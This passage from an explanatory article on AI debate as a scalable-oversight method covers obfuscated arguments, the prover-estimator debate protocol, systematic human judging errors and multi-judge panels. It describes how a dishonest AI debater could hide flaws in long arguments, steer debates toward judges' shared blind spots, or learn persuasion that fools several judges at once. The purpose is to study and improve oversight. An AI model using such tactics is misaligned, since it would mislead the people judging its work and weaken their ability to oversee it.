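The honest AI might still persuade a judge that its own proof is easier to check than a search for factors, so Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would make a debate fail. But they found they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had studied, and those arguments were much harder to tell from honest ones.

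Suppose a critic attacks a correct program with a 100-step argument that two threads will interfere with each other, and one step of the argument is wrong. If the defender can't find the faulty step, a judge who checks ten steps at random has only a 10% chance of finding it.

The same difficulty lets a critic cast doubt on a long honest argument by claiming that it probably contains a mistake somewhere, without naming one. If each of 100 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only 37%. A judge would need to be extremely sure of every step to dismiss the critic's claim.

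### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol for such cases. One AI, the *prover*, has to support its claim, and the other, the *estimator*, has to state probabilities instead of finding the flaw:

1. The prover divides its argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator states how likely each one is to be true.
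3. The prover picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. The prover divides that claim in turn, and the process repeats.
5. When the claims are small enough, a person judges the last one.

The prover earns a reward for correctly identifying errors in the estimator's probabilities. Suppose it divides a false argument into ten claims, one of which is wrong, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks will probably be true, so the estimator is off by only ten percentage points and the prover earns little. If the prover hides the flaw again among ten smaller claims, the error shrinks to about one point, so making an argument that nobody can check is no longer a winning strategy.

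The protocol works only under certain assumptions. An honest prover must know the answers to the smaller claims, and its argument must be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't overturn the whole. If each part has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, then stability with a factor $\rho$ requires that

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \leq \rho \times \epsilon$$

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and a reviewer concludes that most of them did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this conclusion, so $\rho$ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of changing. In a chain of ten steps that must all be right, $\rho$ is 10, and a 5% chance of error in each step could give the conclusion up to a 50% chance of being wrong.

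The protocol rejects a true claim if the only arguments for it are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, but it can mean rejecting correct work, which is also the harm that false objections cause. A developer worried about false objections could make the critic the prover, so that an objection would fail unless the critic could support it with a stable argument. The protocol would then miss real flaws that only unstable arguments can show.

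The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, and the amount it needs rises steeply with the number of claims at each step. The guarantee comes from a mathematical proof, not an experiment. In July 2026 the team corrected an error in the proof that came from an earlier definition of stability.

### Mistakes that people make consistently

The proof also assumes that the person gives the right answer at the last step. If people consistently misjudge some kinds of questions, training can lead the AIs to those questions.

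*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why a low overall error rate offers little protection. Suppose raters misjudge 2% of ordinary questions about code, all of them about one confusing feature of threads. If trained AIs steer half their debates towards that feature, the raters will misjudge half the debates.

The post suggests letting the AI that attacks a claim overrule the human judge on a small share of questions. An argument then wins only if it would still win despite that many human mistakes. The share must be at least as large as the judges' error rate, which is hard to measure without known answers. Replying to a comment about this, the author suggested that larger teams of experts with more time could supply better answers to some questions.

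Another commenter worried that the attacker could use its power on exactly the answers a correct argument needs. A rule meant to guard against human error could then help a false objection defeat a correct answer.

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too little attention to the human judgments that training depends on. They list biased judgment, limited attention and a lack of expertise among the obstacles. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a related workshop proposal, notes that irrelevant alternatives can change which option people prefer, and that people often stop searching once they find something good enough. A rater who stops at the first plausible objection would reward a critic for raising it, whether or not it was true.

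The persuasive techniques that Liu and colleagues tested helped whichever side used them, so both honest and dishonest AIs would learn to use them in training. The two sides' advantages might cancel out, but the judge would have to look for the evidence in longer arguments with more jargon.

### Training against a panel of judges

Using several judges with different backgrounds could make their weaknesses harder to exploit. Suppose three judges each have a separate blind spot covering 10% of questions, and they share another covering 1%. A critic trained to persuade one judge can mislead that judge on 11% of questions, but if it has to persuade a majority, it can exploit only the shared 1%. The critic may still learn to exploit that 1% during training, and then the judges will all agree on the wrong verdict.

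Blind spots may also overlap much more than this. Evidence from panels of AI judges is discouraging. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, just 0.06 points more than the best single judge. The strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes. The paper's formula for the variation in a panel's errors implies that $K$ judges whose errors have a correlation of $c$ are worth

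$$\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)c}$$

independent judges. Seven judges with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 3.2 independent ones, but with a correlation of 0.95 they would be worth only about one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one test among panels that used only Qwen3 models, and about 0.66 to 0.71 among panels that used only MiniMax models. Panels that mixed models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

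Human panels may do better because people differ in ways that copies of a model don't. But those correlations between judges' errors were measured with judges whom no critic was being trained to persuade. A critic trained against a panel gets the most reward from arguments that fool several members at once, so the panel's errors could become more alike during training. A measurement made before training may therefore overstate how much protection the panel gives.
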